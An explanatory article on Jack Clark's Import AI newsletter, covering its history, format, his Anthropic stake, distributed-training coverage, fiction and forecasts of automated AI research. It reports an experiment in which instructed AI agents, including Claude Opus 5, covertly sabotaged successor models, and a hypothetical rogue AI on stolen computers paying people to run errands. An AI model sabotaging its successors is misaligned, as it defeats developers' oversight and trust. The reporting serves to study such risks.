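# Import AI: Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research and policy, 2016 to 2026

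## What is Import AI, and how did it begin?

Import AI is a newsletter about artificial intelligence research that Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, has written roughly once a week since August 2016. In a typical issue Clark summarises a few new papers, explains why each one matters, comments on policy where it seems relevant, and ends with a very short science fiction story. Most of the papers come from arXiv, a public website where researchers post their work, generally before a journal has reviewed it. Clark numbers the issues and refers back to them by number, such as #477, which came out on 19 October 2026.

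Clark also works in the industry the newsletter covers. He joined OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, in the newsletter's first month. At the start of 2021 he and six former colleagues founded Anthropic, a rival company that builds the Claude AI models. He has kept writing the newsletter through both jobs. Two terms come up in almost every issue. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Compute is the processing power needed to train or run one of these systems.

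### A page of jokes, then a job

The first issue, *Import AI* (2016), appeared on 1 August that year and is a few hundred words long. In it, Clark introduced Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, as "a jazz aficionado who has a day job". He compared blaming the data for a biased system to saying the dog ate the homework. He gave a few lines to layer normalization, a technique that shortens the training of some neural networks, and remarked that its results sounded too good. He jokingly credited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to control superintelligent machines, above all with inventing the term "Vingean Reflection". The term honours the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose forecast of a technological singularity Clark would quote seriously to an audience of central bankers ten years later. The issue has no short story or labelled passage of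 interpretation, and several entries are little more than a link and a joke.

The entries soon grew longer. Clark kept some of a reporter's habits. In Issue 2 the founder of a small AI company tells him about its release plans, and in Issue 7 he quotes an engineer whose start-up was testing a heart scanner on Kenyan schoolchildren. He also ran a recurring request, "Please build this for me", for tools he wanted someone to make. In Issue 8 a note on image-generating networks mentions Plato and a wedge of cheese named Frank who works in insurance. Issue 10 includes a discussion of who can afford to do AI research, in which Nando de Freitas of Google DeepMind points out that £20,000 buys three machines, while companies use hundreds or thousands for a typical experiment. In the same issue Clark recommended a lecture on computers that learn to design parts of AI systems, a topic that would become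 one of his main subjects a decade later.

Issue 4 of *Import AI*, on 22 August 2016, ended with a section headed "OpenAI imports Jack". In it, Clark announced his new job as OpenAI's Strategy and Communications Director, which he described as explaining AI to journalists, researchers, regulators and anyone else interested. He said he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time.

Import AI therefore began three weeks before Clark's job at OpenAI was announced, although profiles sometimes reverse the order. *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), lists the newsletter among the things Clark took up alongside work at OpenAI. The same profile reports that in 2015 Clark interviewed Greg Brockman, who was about to co-found OpenAI, then switched off the recorder and asked how he could come and work there. He stayed in touch for months. On 2 August 2016,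 the day after Issue 1, Clark told a Bloomberg colleague that he had already left and planned to spend a few months studying AI before moving into the field. His editor, Alistair Barr, remembers walking with him to a bench by San Francisco Bay that summer, when Clark said he was resigning to join OpenAI. The two recollections differ slightly on how settled the plan was. In both, Clark already wanted to work for one of the laboratories he was covering before the newsletter existed, which makes the three-week gap seem less important.

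### The posts and the publication

Before OpenAI, Clark covered data centres and distributed systems for The Register, a British technology site, and then AI for Bloomberg, where he claims to have been "the world's only neural network reporter". The method he later used for Import AI dates from those years. According to 凤凰网, he spent two years printing research papers at Bloomberg's expense and plotting their results on charts. He noticed that nearly all the researchers used Nvidia's chips, but tried unsuccessfully to turn this into a story. Andrej Karpathy, later a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that Clark was the only reporter he kept answering as a doctoral student, because Clark had read the papers.

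Clark rose to Policy Director at OpenAI. He left with the group that founded Anthropic in January 2021 and became its Head of Policy. Since 11 March 2026, when the company announced the Anthropic Institute, he has led the Institute as Head of Public Benefit (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks*, 2026). Sarah Heck took over the public policy team. The Institute combines three of Anthropic's research teams, which test the limits of its models, study how people use them and track their effect on jobs. Anthropic says the Institute's purpose is to tell the world what the company learns while building its systems. That is close to the job description Clark gave in Issue 4, and closer to the newsletter than a policy director's usual duties are.

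The newsletter got longer but stayed close to weekly. Issue #477 came out 533 weeks after Issue 1, so Clark has published in about nine weeks out of ten. In *Import AI 387*, he explained a thin issue by saying that he would rather keep to the weekly schedule than save up material for a fuller one. Issue #482, from late 2026, has four research items and a story, and at well over 2,000 words it is several times the length of the first issue. Clark publishes some essays that are too long for the usual format under the label Import A-Idea, which he describes in *Import AI 410* as "an occasional longer form essay series".

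Clark hosted the newsletter on his own website for roughly its first six years. In *Import AI 320*, he told readers that it "now publishes via Substack", a service that handles email lists and paid subscriptions. Clark (2023) repeated the note in *Import AI 321* on 21 March, so the move happened that month or shortly before. The old site still carries copies, and by #377 Clark was saying that the newsletter appeared first on Substack. Paying subscribers can comment and get some essays early. Clark calls this an experiment and says he plans to release at least some of the paid material to everyone later.

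Readership figures are scarce and come from biographical notes. On the About page of his website, Clark gives a figure of 70,000 readers a week. The page is undated, but it lists an appointment that ended in 2024 and still calls him Head of Policy, so the figure probably dates from between 2024 and early 2026. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a note from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that made him a commissioner in one of its AI programmes, gives "more than 100,000 people every week". It uses the job title he took in March 2026. If both counts are sound, the audience has grown by more than 40 per cent in a short time, but neither page defines a reader.

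### Making AI legible

Clark gives his reason for writing on the same About page. He says the greatest challenge of the century is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. He believes that solving "these information asymmetries" will naturally lead people to build what they need to stay stable through a period of great change. The asymmetry here is that the people building AI systems know much more about them than the officials, voters and workers who will have to live with them.

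This combines two claims. The more modest one is that a patient reader of papers can narrow the gap by writing down each week what the papers found and why it matters. Import AI is fair evidence for that, though it is not always easy to read. #482 deals with kernels, thermal simulators and millimetre-wave radar, and Clark explains only some of this. The more ambitious claim, implied by the word "naturally", is that suitable institutions will follow once people can see what is happening. Clark's own later writing gives some reason to doubt this. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, complained that much of the world outside Anthropic "seems to be in denial" about what AI systems can already do, even though the newsletter had been summarising public papers for nearly ten years.

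The AI Index, an annual report on AI progress from Stanford University, is the clearest case of an institution growing out of this kind of work. As Clark tells it, he ran into some of the academics who were planning it and found that he had already made the graphs they had in mind. He kept a spreadsheet of AI systems' scores on Atari video games, on ImageNet (a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs) and on machine translation. To fill it in, he had read many papers, found comparable measurements and worked out which were meaningful. The academics took the charts as proof that he had done the reading, and he became a co-founder. He was a member from 2017 to 2024. The charts date from his time at Bloomberg, so the Index grew out of the same work as the newsletter more than out of the newsletter itself.

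In 2026 Clark used the archive in a way he had not planned. He gave an AI system the back issues and asked it to pull out every item on AI systems doing AI research. It then read the underlying papers and drew charts from them. When he asked for 20 more, it went through a few hundred papers and produced graphs based on some benchmarks he had never seen. The system did in minutes what used to take him weeks. He admitted in #458 that machines can now "obviously" do the whole newsletter, and said one reason he carries on is that writing it keeps his own interests fresh enough to steer the machines.

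There is little documented evidence of the newsletter's influence. A press article that links to Clark's site credits him with being the first to flag a research paper, in "his weekly AI research newsletter". Clark sat on the United States' National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024 and has worked with the OECD, but he was a senior figure at an AI company, so those roles can't be attributed to Import AI. The newsletter's influence through his speeches is better documented. On 17 October 2026 he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) told subscribers that such speeches "draw heavily from the newsletter".

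The newsletter's years of careful summaries also give Clark's forecasts more credibility with some readers. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in April 2025 that he tends to ignore grand statements about the future from AI laboratories, which make them while raising money and trying to shape policy. Although Clark helps to run an AI company, Willison makes a partial exception for him because of his "excellent long-running newsletter".

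### Reporting on one's own industry

In January 2026 Forbes estimated Clark's fortune at $3.7 billion (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the filing listed 242.3 million shares under Clark's name. This was about 1.4 per cent of the company, worth $14.3 billion at the last private price. He sold a small part of his stake in the November offering. FutureSearch (2026) values the 238.9 million shares he kept at $23.2 billion, based on the closing price on the first day of trading.

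Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which reduces what Clark stands to keep, but the share price still matters because it also determines how much there is to give. The co-founders may not sell for 365 days after the offering, so Clark will spend a year writing about Anthropic's competitors with nearly all of his holding tied up in the company. He also has power there. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and six other people hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through an entity named Founder LLC, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Lichtenberg's account of the filing implies that the six are the other co-founders, including Clark.

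None of this appears beside the items it bears on. In *Import AI 482*, Clark reports a test in which Anthropic's Opus 5 came first at improving software for Huawei's chips, ahead of a model from OpenAI. He then discusses what the result means for American export controls, on which Anthropic's policy team has declared a position. Another item covers a new start-up that hopes to loosen the hold of "companies like Anthropic and OpenAI" on the field. He does not mention anywhere in the issue that he co-founded Anthropic. He did much the same in Issue 6, a couple of weeks after announcing his move to OpenAI, when he urged readers to put questions to Karpathy "of OpenAI" without repeating that he was joining the same laboratory. Regular subscribers would have known about the move, and most of them surely know about Anthropic now, but someone who finds a single item through a search engine may not.

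The newsletter's coverage includes results that do not favour Claude. Outside researchers produced the rankings in #482, and in one of them an OpenAI model ties with Claude for first place. In #481 Clark describes an experiment in which AI agents secretly tried to sabotage a successor model they were helping to build. Claude Opus 5 was one of the two strongest saboteurs and planted its sabotage in about half of its runs. A writer trying to protect Anthropic's share price could have chosen a different paper that week. Clark's selection is harder to check than his summaries, though, because readers can compare a summary with the original paper but cannot see which papers he read and left out.

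Clark addressed his own position most directly in #477, in his introduction to the text of the IMF lecture. He calls himself at once a narrator of what is happening in AI, a "principle [sic] agent" behind it and a translator between communities. He says he is trying to be truthful and to be clear about "my own culpability", and that this is a permanent work in progress.

This has some value as disclosure. Clark tells readers that he is a participant in what he narrates, and he accepts a share of the responsibility for whatever follows, which few executives do in writing. But the passage addresses the harm he may have helped to cause, not whether his interests bias his reporting, and it doesn't mention shares or votes. It also doesn't help readers judge evidence that only an insider can supply. In the lecture, Clark supports his case for rapid progress partly with a figure from inside Anthropic,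 whose researchers, he says, now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He knows this through the same job that gives him a stake in the audience believing it. With the research papers, readers can at least check what he reports by following the link at the end of each item.

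## How does an issue work, from research summary to short story?

Nearly all the research items in Import AI follow the same plan. Clark opens *Import AI 480*, from late 2026, with a typical one. The headline is "AI Science startup converts a quantum conjecture into a theorem", and the teaser below it is "An evocative taste of the singularity". In a short introductory paragraph, Clark writes that people stopped finding it remarkable a few years ago that computers could recognise objects in pictures, and that the same thing is now happening with computers that add to human knowledge. He names the company, Physical Superintelligence, which uses AI to do science, only after this introduction.

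The next passage, "What they did", is almost entirely quoted from the company. The conjecture, by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, had been open since 2008. Physical Superintelligence's research system, which runs on an Anthropic model unavailable to the public, completed a proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The company then ran the system on related problems, and it improved the result twice while working on them.

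Clark explains the conjecture only with the company's phrase about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Roughly, it implies that on most inputs an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one without consulting the input vastly more often, so an exponential advantage needs a problem with special structure. Clark reports who proved it, with what and how fast, but readers have to follow the link for the mathematics.

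Clark then explains what the result means in a passage labelled "Why this matters", which is where he interprets results. Here he follows the label with "we are in the singularity". He defines the singularity as a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. He presents the proof as a taste of that period, with mostly automated researchers "spitting out results" that humans must then understand. The item ends with a link to the company's blog post.

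The label is supposed to mark where reporting ends, but Clark already starts interpreting in the teaser. The reported facts in the middle are that a system found one hard proof in three days. Clark's definition compares the speed of discovery with the speed of understanding, and one theorem can't establish either. He also doesn't say how long mathematicians needed to follow the proof.

Clark sometimes stays close to a paper's result and sometimes speculates well beyond it. In #479 he describes a benchmark of 50 games and web tasks in which the clock keeps running while the model thinks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 36 per cent, while some models got closer to 70 or 80 per cent when the researchers paused the clock. Clark adds one sentence of interpretation, saying that the low scores show where AI agents will break. In #480 he describes a Meta sensor glove that records how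 hands handle objects, then imagines a rogue AI on stolen computers paying people to wear the gloves and run its errands. "I am not endorsing this particular future!" he adds. He says he finds it helpful to ask of any paper how an AI would use it.

Clark sometimes adds a calculation too. A 2016 paper by NASA researchers proposed starting a self-sustaining industry on the Moon with 12 to 41 tonnes of machinery. He estimates that SpaceX's Starship rocket could deliver the machinery for between $1.5 billion and $4.2 billion, though he doesn't explain how he calculated this.

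The closing link is sometimes wrong or missing. In *Import AI 388*, Clark ended an item about Omni-Math, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, with the title of an unrelated paper on how language models track word order. In early 2017, Clark left out a link and supplied it a week later under the heading "The riddle of the missing research paper".

### Building a trend: distributed training

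Clark develops his stronger arguments over many issues. In a 2025 podcast interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he said that some real news comes from combining public facts to reveal something new. His example was the Substack publication SemiAnalysis, but the description also fits his own coverage of distributed training (training one model across computers in several places).

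Developers normally train a large model on thousands of chips in one place, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and long-distance connections are slow. Distributed methods let each site work alone and combine its results with the others' only occasionally. Clark covered an early one, Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, in #349. In #367 he covered DiPaCo, a Google technique for "poorly connected" machines, and already wrote of "breaking AI policy" in the headline, although Google had trained only a prototype. He was more careful in #384, writing that a method from the start-up Nous Research could be a big deal "or could be a nothingburger". Nous had published a very short preliminary paper on it.

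The runs that followed gave him a series to track. Size here means parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Issue | Run | Parameters | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| #381, August 2024 | Prime Intellect's first model | 1 billion | Used an open version of DiLoCo |
| #393, December 2024 | INTELLECT-1, also from Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Contributors in several countries |
| #409, April 2025 | INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning |
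| #449, March 2026 | Covenant's model | 72 billion | The largest so far |
| #480, late 2026 | Core Automation's model | 32 billion | Two clusters about 9,000 miles apart |

In *Import AI 393*, Clark gives enough detail on INTELLECT-1 for readers to judge it. With no communication between sites, the chips did useful work at 43 per cent of their theoretical maximum. That fell to 41.4 per cent with all the sites in the United States and to 36.2 per cent with sites around the world, a loss of about a sixth. The finished model scored 37.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama model had scored 35.1 and its successor 45.3. INTELLECT-1 got 26 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, where guessing would get 25. Clark's verdict of "well but not amazingly" seems generous given these scores.

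In the same issue he guessed that the first 30-billion-parameter distributed run would arrive by April 2025. That month, in Import AI #409, he wrote "Prediction confirmed", because Prime Intellect had begun training INTELLECT-2 with 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe. But INTELLECT-1 was trained from scratch on text, while INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, which improves an existing model by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. Much of that work divides easily among machines that seldom communicate, so the jump from 10 to 32 billion parameters overstates progress on the harder problem of synchronizing distant sites. Clark's item mentions reinforcement learning only in the title of the post it links to.

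He next predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. The 72-billion-parameter model appeared about three months after that, in #449, which Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates to 16 March 2026. The prediction may still have been correct by Clark's own standard, since he had counted INTELLECT-2 from the start of training, and the issue's date doesn't show when the later run began.

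Core Automation, a start-up whose founders held senior posts at OpenAI and Google, trained a model on 160 chips in the United States and 160 in Asia. The two sites used different hardware and exchanged the model in fragments, staggered over every 50 training steps. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of itself for any given piece of text, so it needed much less compute than an ordinary model of the same size. Clark notes that there have been larger distributed runs, but he is more interested that a very quiet company chose to publish. He reads this as a sign that newer start-ups cannot buy enough compute in one place. Core Automation eventually wants to train models on satellites.

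Clark has drawn much the same policy lesson throughout. In #387, from October 2024, he wrote that much of AI policy rests on the "load-bearing assumption" that governments can control the most advanced AI by monitoring large concentrations of computers. In #393 he wrote that it is fairly easy to track a cloud customer with 5,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, but far harder to track people with 100 each who could now train a model together. Companies that American export controls cut off from the best chips could also pool the chips they have.

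The runs support part of this, since they show that the engineering works and the size of the largest run grew 72-fold in about nineteen months. But they fall far short of the most advanced models, which such rules are meant to cover. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, had about 400 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens, a common rough measure of training effort, puts Meta's run at about 600 times the size of INTELLECT-1's. Even the 72-billion-parameter model is less than a fifth the size of Meta's. Clark conceded in #387 that Prime Intellect "has some way to go", but he then got the run's size wrong, calling 500 billion parameters "a big difference already" from earlier runs when the run he was describing had 10 billion.

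Prime Intellect and Core Automation weren't hiding, either. Prime Intellect put up a public leaderboard of contributors. Core Automation used recent high-end Nvidia chips, so its run is weak evidence of what a company under export controls could do with older ones. A rule based on the total compute used to train a model would still apply however many buildings the developer used, though it would be harder to enforce by watching data centres. The evidence supports a narrower warning, that anyone looking for customers with 5,000 chips would miss 320 chips on two continents, which are enough to train a model of modest size. Clark's argument is still a forecast for the most capable models.

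### Searching the archive with AI

For most of the decade, a series like this depended on Clark's reading and memory. That changed in 2026, when he had an AI system search his back issues. In #458, published that May, he explains that he saved the procedure as a "skill", a set of instructions the system can follow again on request. He has since used it to explore biology, picking out the graphs that interest him and reading the papers behind them.

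Deciding which measurements are meaningful takes the most judgement, and it is the step Clark explains least. He calls the automated version of himself "much more reliable" than the original, but he gives no error rate and doesn't say how many of the graphs he checked. A chart that joins scores from two tests run under different conditions looks as convincing as a sound one. Errors like this could weaken Clark's essay on automated AI research in #455, which used data from the search.

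Another weakness is that a search of the archive can find only what Clark chose to cover. The method may help with this, though, because the system also brought in papers from outside the archive.

### Limits as a research source

Clark alone decides what goes into Import AI, and his tastes are broad. Issue #480 covers the quantum proof, Meta's gloves and a ten-year-old plan for factories on the Moon. In #479 he summarises an American military intelligence report on weapons in space, which he says he read to relax. This range makes the newsletter more enjoyable but a poor sample of the field, since a count of its items by topic would reflect Clark's interests as well as the research.

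He also relies heavily on what developers say about their own work. That matters less for the quantum proof, because checking it in Lean replaces much of a referee's work. But in #393 he repeated Nous Research's statement that its 15-billion-parameter run "meets or exceeds centralized training" while the run was still under way and before he had covered the technical details. He did better in #457 with Aurora, a new algorithm for adjusting a model during training. He called it "unclear" whether it could beat AdamW, the standard method, and noted that Aurora's developers had tested it only at small scale, that an outside researcher had already reproduced the gain, and that many earlier attempts to beat AdamW had failed.

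Clark occasionally prints readers' objections to his judgments. In Issue 17, from November 2016, he attacked a paper that tried to infer criminality from photographs of faces, said he could see no merit in it and invited anyone who disagreed to write in. Several readers did, arguing that the experiment might be worth running. The next issue carried their objection and his reply that he would want the paper to devote far more space to the ethics.

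The risk of building too much on a single paper is harder to remove, because the "Why this matters" format encourages it. In #387 Clark covered a study by Apple researchers, who reworded school maths problems and found that every model's score fell. The researchers questioned whether the models could reason at all. Clark noticed that the largest models lost the least, and took this as "a very optimistic sign" that they could reason crudely. One benchmark could not settle whether they could, but his wording ("I think", "to me", "may") at least makes clear that this is his own view. The glove scenario in #480 goes further, and is practically a short story placed under a research paper. In the story at the end of an issue, he can speculate in the same way without implying that a paper supports him.

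### Tech Tales

The first story appeared in Issue 17, under the heading "Crazy&Weird", after Clark proposed the idea to readers and they voted yes. It is set in an unlit Chinese factory in 2025. Software agents rearrange the production line, invent new products and send them by drone to a human focus group. When the machines can't diagnose a fault, they post pictures of it to an online marketplace where human engineers work out a fix. A reader, Jack Galler, wrote the story in Issue 19. Clark changed the heading to "Tech Micro Tales" in Issue 21 and to "Tech Tales" in Issue 22, at the end of 2016.

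Those early stories have no closing note. By 2024 Clark was ending his stories with a line that begins "Things that inspired this story" and lists his sources, much as "Read more" does for a research item. Readers can use it to tell which parts of the fiction come from research or policy and which from Clark's own life. For a story in #409 about programmers who lose their well-paid jobs to AI, the sources include the restaurants in big technology companies' offices and a Blink-182 concert at a cloud storage conference.

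"Operationalization of the Sentience Accords", in issue #388, is a single paragraph from an imaginary official guide of 2030. It sorts AI systems into five levels of consciousness. Developers may release systems at the first two levels freely. A named safety authority must test level 3 systems before release, and level 4 systems also need continuing checks on how people use them and on their "System Welfare". Nobody may release level 5 systems, and only a few government bodies and their private partners may study or run them. Clark's closing note mentions the moral status of AI systems and his dreams of windowless rooms where people work out policy over coffee in styrofoam cups.

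A research summary would have to explain how consciousness is measured. The guide refers only to "associated tests", as an official with no agreed theory might. The form also lets Clark show an injustice without arguing that it is one. Welfare first appears in the guide at level 4, but the most conscious systems are locked up with no further mention of it. Five issues later Clark returned to this world in a story set two years before the Accords. A researcher trains a model on psychiatric interviews and lets it go online to study itself, until an unidentified caller tells him that the authorities have impounded it and suspended his licence. He protests that it was harmless, and Clark leaves open whether he is right.

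"As I Lay Dreaming", in #458, is much longer and more emotional. A father takes his dying daughter to a centre that can put her to sleep but can't yet wake her. Her parents grow older and her brother grows up while AI transforms medicine. Eventually a machine sends the family a treatment plan and asks for their consent. She wakes, still a child, and laughs at how old they look. Clark introduces the story as an attempt to imagine a positive singularity.

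The lecture in the same issue treats faster science as a general benefit and says that slowing AI down would probably be good if the world could coordinate it. In the story, every extra year of research is another year without the girl, the kind of individual loss that policy arguments tend to obscure by averaging over many people. The story is less convincing about everyone else. Clark mentions in passing that "no wars visited the part of the world where they lived", which implies that wars visited other parts, but he writes a happy ending for one lucky family and leaves the others out.

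The story in #480, "Life as a beyond human form of sculpture", has hardly any plot. A therapist machine sees each client as a shape made from the meaning of everything in their life, and gives advice that slowly changes the shape. It worries most about clients whose shapes are very small, because their lives are narrow, or unlike anyone else's. A second machine, the meta-therapist, watches the therapists for harm, and its builders let outsiders see how it works. When they tried adding more machines above it, the reports became too abstract for people to follow, so thousands of humans now study the meta-therapist instead.

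Clark lists therapy, the oversight of automated systems, and spies and double agents as his inspirations. The story builds on a real proposal, using AI to supervise AI, and raises the question of where the chain of supervision should stop. It also suggests a problem that adding supervisors wouldn't solve. The therapist treats being different as a symptom, and nobody says who decided what a "harmonious" person looks like. It becomes hard to say who is treating whom, because the human overseers adjust the meta-therapist and their changes pass down through the therapists to the public.

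The themes of the stories seem to have shifted, judging by those in Issues 17 to 29 and half a dozen from 2024 to 2026. The early ones usually have a date and a place, and most of the machines belong to somebody. Tiny listening chips fall on an embassy in Beijing, a marketer spends years building a fake celebrity, and badly connected software orders a warehouse full of butter. The later ones are more often about the minds of the machines and what people owe them, and several are dated only as before, during or after an event called "the uplift". Some of the later worries also appear in the early stories. In Issue 28, from early 2017, a man who hunts automated accounts across the internet begins to suspect that some of them no longer take orders from people.

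Clark says in #458 that the stories are where he wrestles with the implications of the technologies he is learning about. YesPress' profile *Jack Clark* quotes him calling them "messages in a bottle" from a "semi-frightening AI lab", but gives no source for the words. He no longer writes every line himself. In the same lecture, he mentions that in May 2026 he had an AI system generate an AI character's speech.

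## How fast has Clark expected AI to progress, and how are the forecasts doing?

Clark's expectations for AI were modest when he started the newsletter. In Issue 8, from 2016, he wrote that AI could save power in data centres, do basic classification and work out good arrangements of various things, but that AI systems "can't really act independently of us in interesting ways". He was bolder two issues later, when he recommended the lecture on computers that design parts of AI systems. He predicted that the next generation of software would copy some of good researchers' intuition about how to arrange a neural network, but gave no date. His main forecast of 2026 depends on how far machines have acquired that intuition.

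By October 2024 Clark thought that the largest language models could probably reason, if crudely. In #458 he lists how his own use of AI changed over the same period. In the summer of 2023 he used it to check his work for typos. A year later he was using it to collect the text of his newsletter, and in January 2025 he asked it how to prepare for superintelligence. He compiled the list afterwards, for a lecture on how fast AI was moving, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made at the time. In #477 he says he has tried since 2016 to convince people that AI systems might "one day" be able to build themselves, and in 2026 he put a date on this prediction.

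### The case for automated AI research by 2028

In *Import AI 455*, published in May 2026, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, meaning an AI system that can build its own successor with no human involved. He gave 30 per cent for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026, which leaves about 30 per cent for 2028 and 40 per cent for later or never. He thought a small model might train its successor within a year or two, but that this would be harder with the best models, which cost much more and take the work of many people.

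The evidence is public and consists mostly of benchmark scores.

| Test | Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems in software projects | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Rerun a published paper's code and answer questions about the output | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 past machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
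| Anthropic's speed test | Make the code that trains a small language model run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Improve small models by training them further | – | 25–28% (April 2026), against 51% for humans |

Clark also uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Clark gives 30 seconds for 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, about 6 hours for 2025 and about 12 hours for early 2026, a 1,440-fold increase overall. He cites Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, who thought it reasonable to expect about 100 hours by the end of 2026. Much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments,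 and Clark argues that AI systems can now do these. A 50 per cent success rate is too low to leave a system unsupervised on a 12-hour task, but systems succeed more often on shorter ones.

PostTrainBench is the closest of these tests to what Clark is forecasting, and AI systems do worst on it. The human score comes from the versions of the same small models that their developers released, so the AI systems were competing with professional teams. Clark says the systems achieved about half the improvement that humans did, but they actually got about half the human score. The improvement also depends on the untrained models' starting scores, which he doesn't give. The speed test has a weaker human comparison. Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours for a fourfold speed-up, but Clark doesn't say how much of a speed-up a good engineer could reach in a month.

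Clark warns readers at the start that every benchmark has flaws and asks them to look at the trend across all the benchmarks. That works if the flaws are unrelated, but most of these tests share one. A computer can check the answers, which makes the tasks easier to train for. Clark concedes this for kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on a chip, but it applies to most of his table.

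### From engineering to research

Clark concludes that AI can already automate a vast part of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. He is less sure about research, but he argues that most progress in AI doesn't take much inspiration. Researchers take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Occasionally, an idea changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The rest is hard work of the kind the benchmarks measure, so even an uncreative AI system could improve its successors, though more slowly than a creative one.

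Clark says he puts 2027 no higher than 30 per cent because AI research needs some creativity and "heterodox insights", which AI systems had not yet shown in a major way. In May there was little evidence of either. Mathematicians had used a Google system on about 700 of the problems left by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they thought was mildly interesting. Clark also considered it a weak negative sign that people still cited Move 37, a surprising move by a Go-playing program, ten years after the game. Two issues later, in #457, Clark described an experiment by Prime Intellect in which AI agents improved the training of other models but struggled to come up with original ideas.

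Clark thinks that if automated AI research hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that human invention will have to repair. He is right to commit himself, but this is too strong a conclusion to draw from an outcome he gives a 40 per cent chance. A shortage of compute could also cause the delay, as could a decision by companies or governments to hold back, which Clark has said he would welcome if they could coordinate it.

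Critics have mostly attacked the next predicted step, recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, describes the extreme version, an intelligence explosion, as AI becoming "godlike nearly instantaneously" once it passes some threshold. He has grown sceptical that the debate about AI safety should revolve around this scenario. The writer Ramez Naam had argued on Smith's blog in September that no such explosion is imminent.

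The most concrete objection is diminishing returns. In work that Clark summarised in #475, the philosopher Toby Ord found that ten times as many AI agents working together achieve only about as much as one agent given three to five times as much text to think with. The agents get in one another's way, as people do in large teams. The loss grows with scale, so a hundred times as many agents would match one agent given 9 to 25 times as much text. Clark later asked an audience to imagine a billion virtual scientists, where the world now has ten million human ones. If Ord's rate held for science, that hundredfold increase would achieve much less than a hundred times as much.

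Ord doesn't think this rules out an explosion. He had hoped the agents would coordinate worse than they do, because that would have made an explosion less likely. Diminishing returns also have little effect on Clark's 60 per cent estimate, since a system could train its successor unaided even if the successor were only slightly better. They matter much more for the "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future" that Clark expects afterwards.

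### Errors that compound

One danger Clark sees in that future is that alignment errors too small to notice in one model could compound as each generation of AI trains the next. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers intend. If an alignment technique is 99.9 per cent accurate, its accuracy falls to 95.1 per cent after 50 generations (0.999 to the 50th power) and to 60.6 per cent after 500 (Clark prints 60.5).

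The calculation assumes that each generation loses the same proportion and nobody repairs anything. If checks at each step prevented nine-tenths of the loss, 95.1 per cent would remain after 500 generations, the same as after 50 generations without checks. Five hundred generations would also take a very long time at a few models a year, so the example is worrying only if the loop runs much faster than it does now. Clark also doesn't explain what "99.9 per cent accurate" would measure.

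But the assumption could also be too optimistic. The calculation assumes that errors are accidents of a constant size, and a badly aligned model might do more damage to its successor than a well-aligned one would. The sabotage experiment in #481 gives some reason to worry about this, since Clark reports that the agents successfully planted sabotage in 135 of 374 runs. The researchers had told them to do it, so the result is evidence that the agents can plant sabotage, not that they intend to.

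### Predictions with dates

In the Oxford lecture of 20 May 2026, which he printed in #458, Clark extended the forecast into a calendar.

| Date | Prediction |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | AI is good enough at biology to be highly relevant to scientific progress and potentially to the spread of bioweapons |
| April 2027 | A team of humans and an AI system makes a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize |
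| November 2027 | Autonomous companies earn tens of millions of dollars, and companies of humans and AI earn hundreds of millions to billions |
| April 2028 | Two-legged robots start doing useful work alongside human tradespeople |
| December 2028 | AI systems can design their own successors autonomously |

Clark also made predictions about his own life for the same dates. He predicted that AI systems would be running parts of it by November 2026, that he would have made "massive changes" to his career by April 2027, mostly through talking to an AI system, and that one would help him reach a conceptual breakthrough in December 2028.

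The list is only slightly easier to score than most talk about the future of AI. Nobel committees often take decades to recognize work, so nobody will be able to score the April 2027 entry when that date arrives. Tens of millions in revenue is a clear figure, but "autonomous" could describe a company with no staff or one with a few people signing forms. The last entry doesn't quite match the rest of the lecture, in which Clark says he believes a self-building system could arrive within two years (by May 2028) "and possibly sooner".

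### Has the singularity begun?

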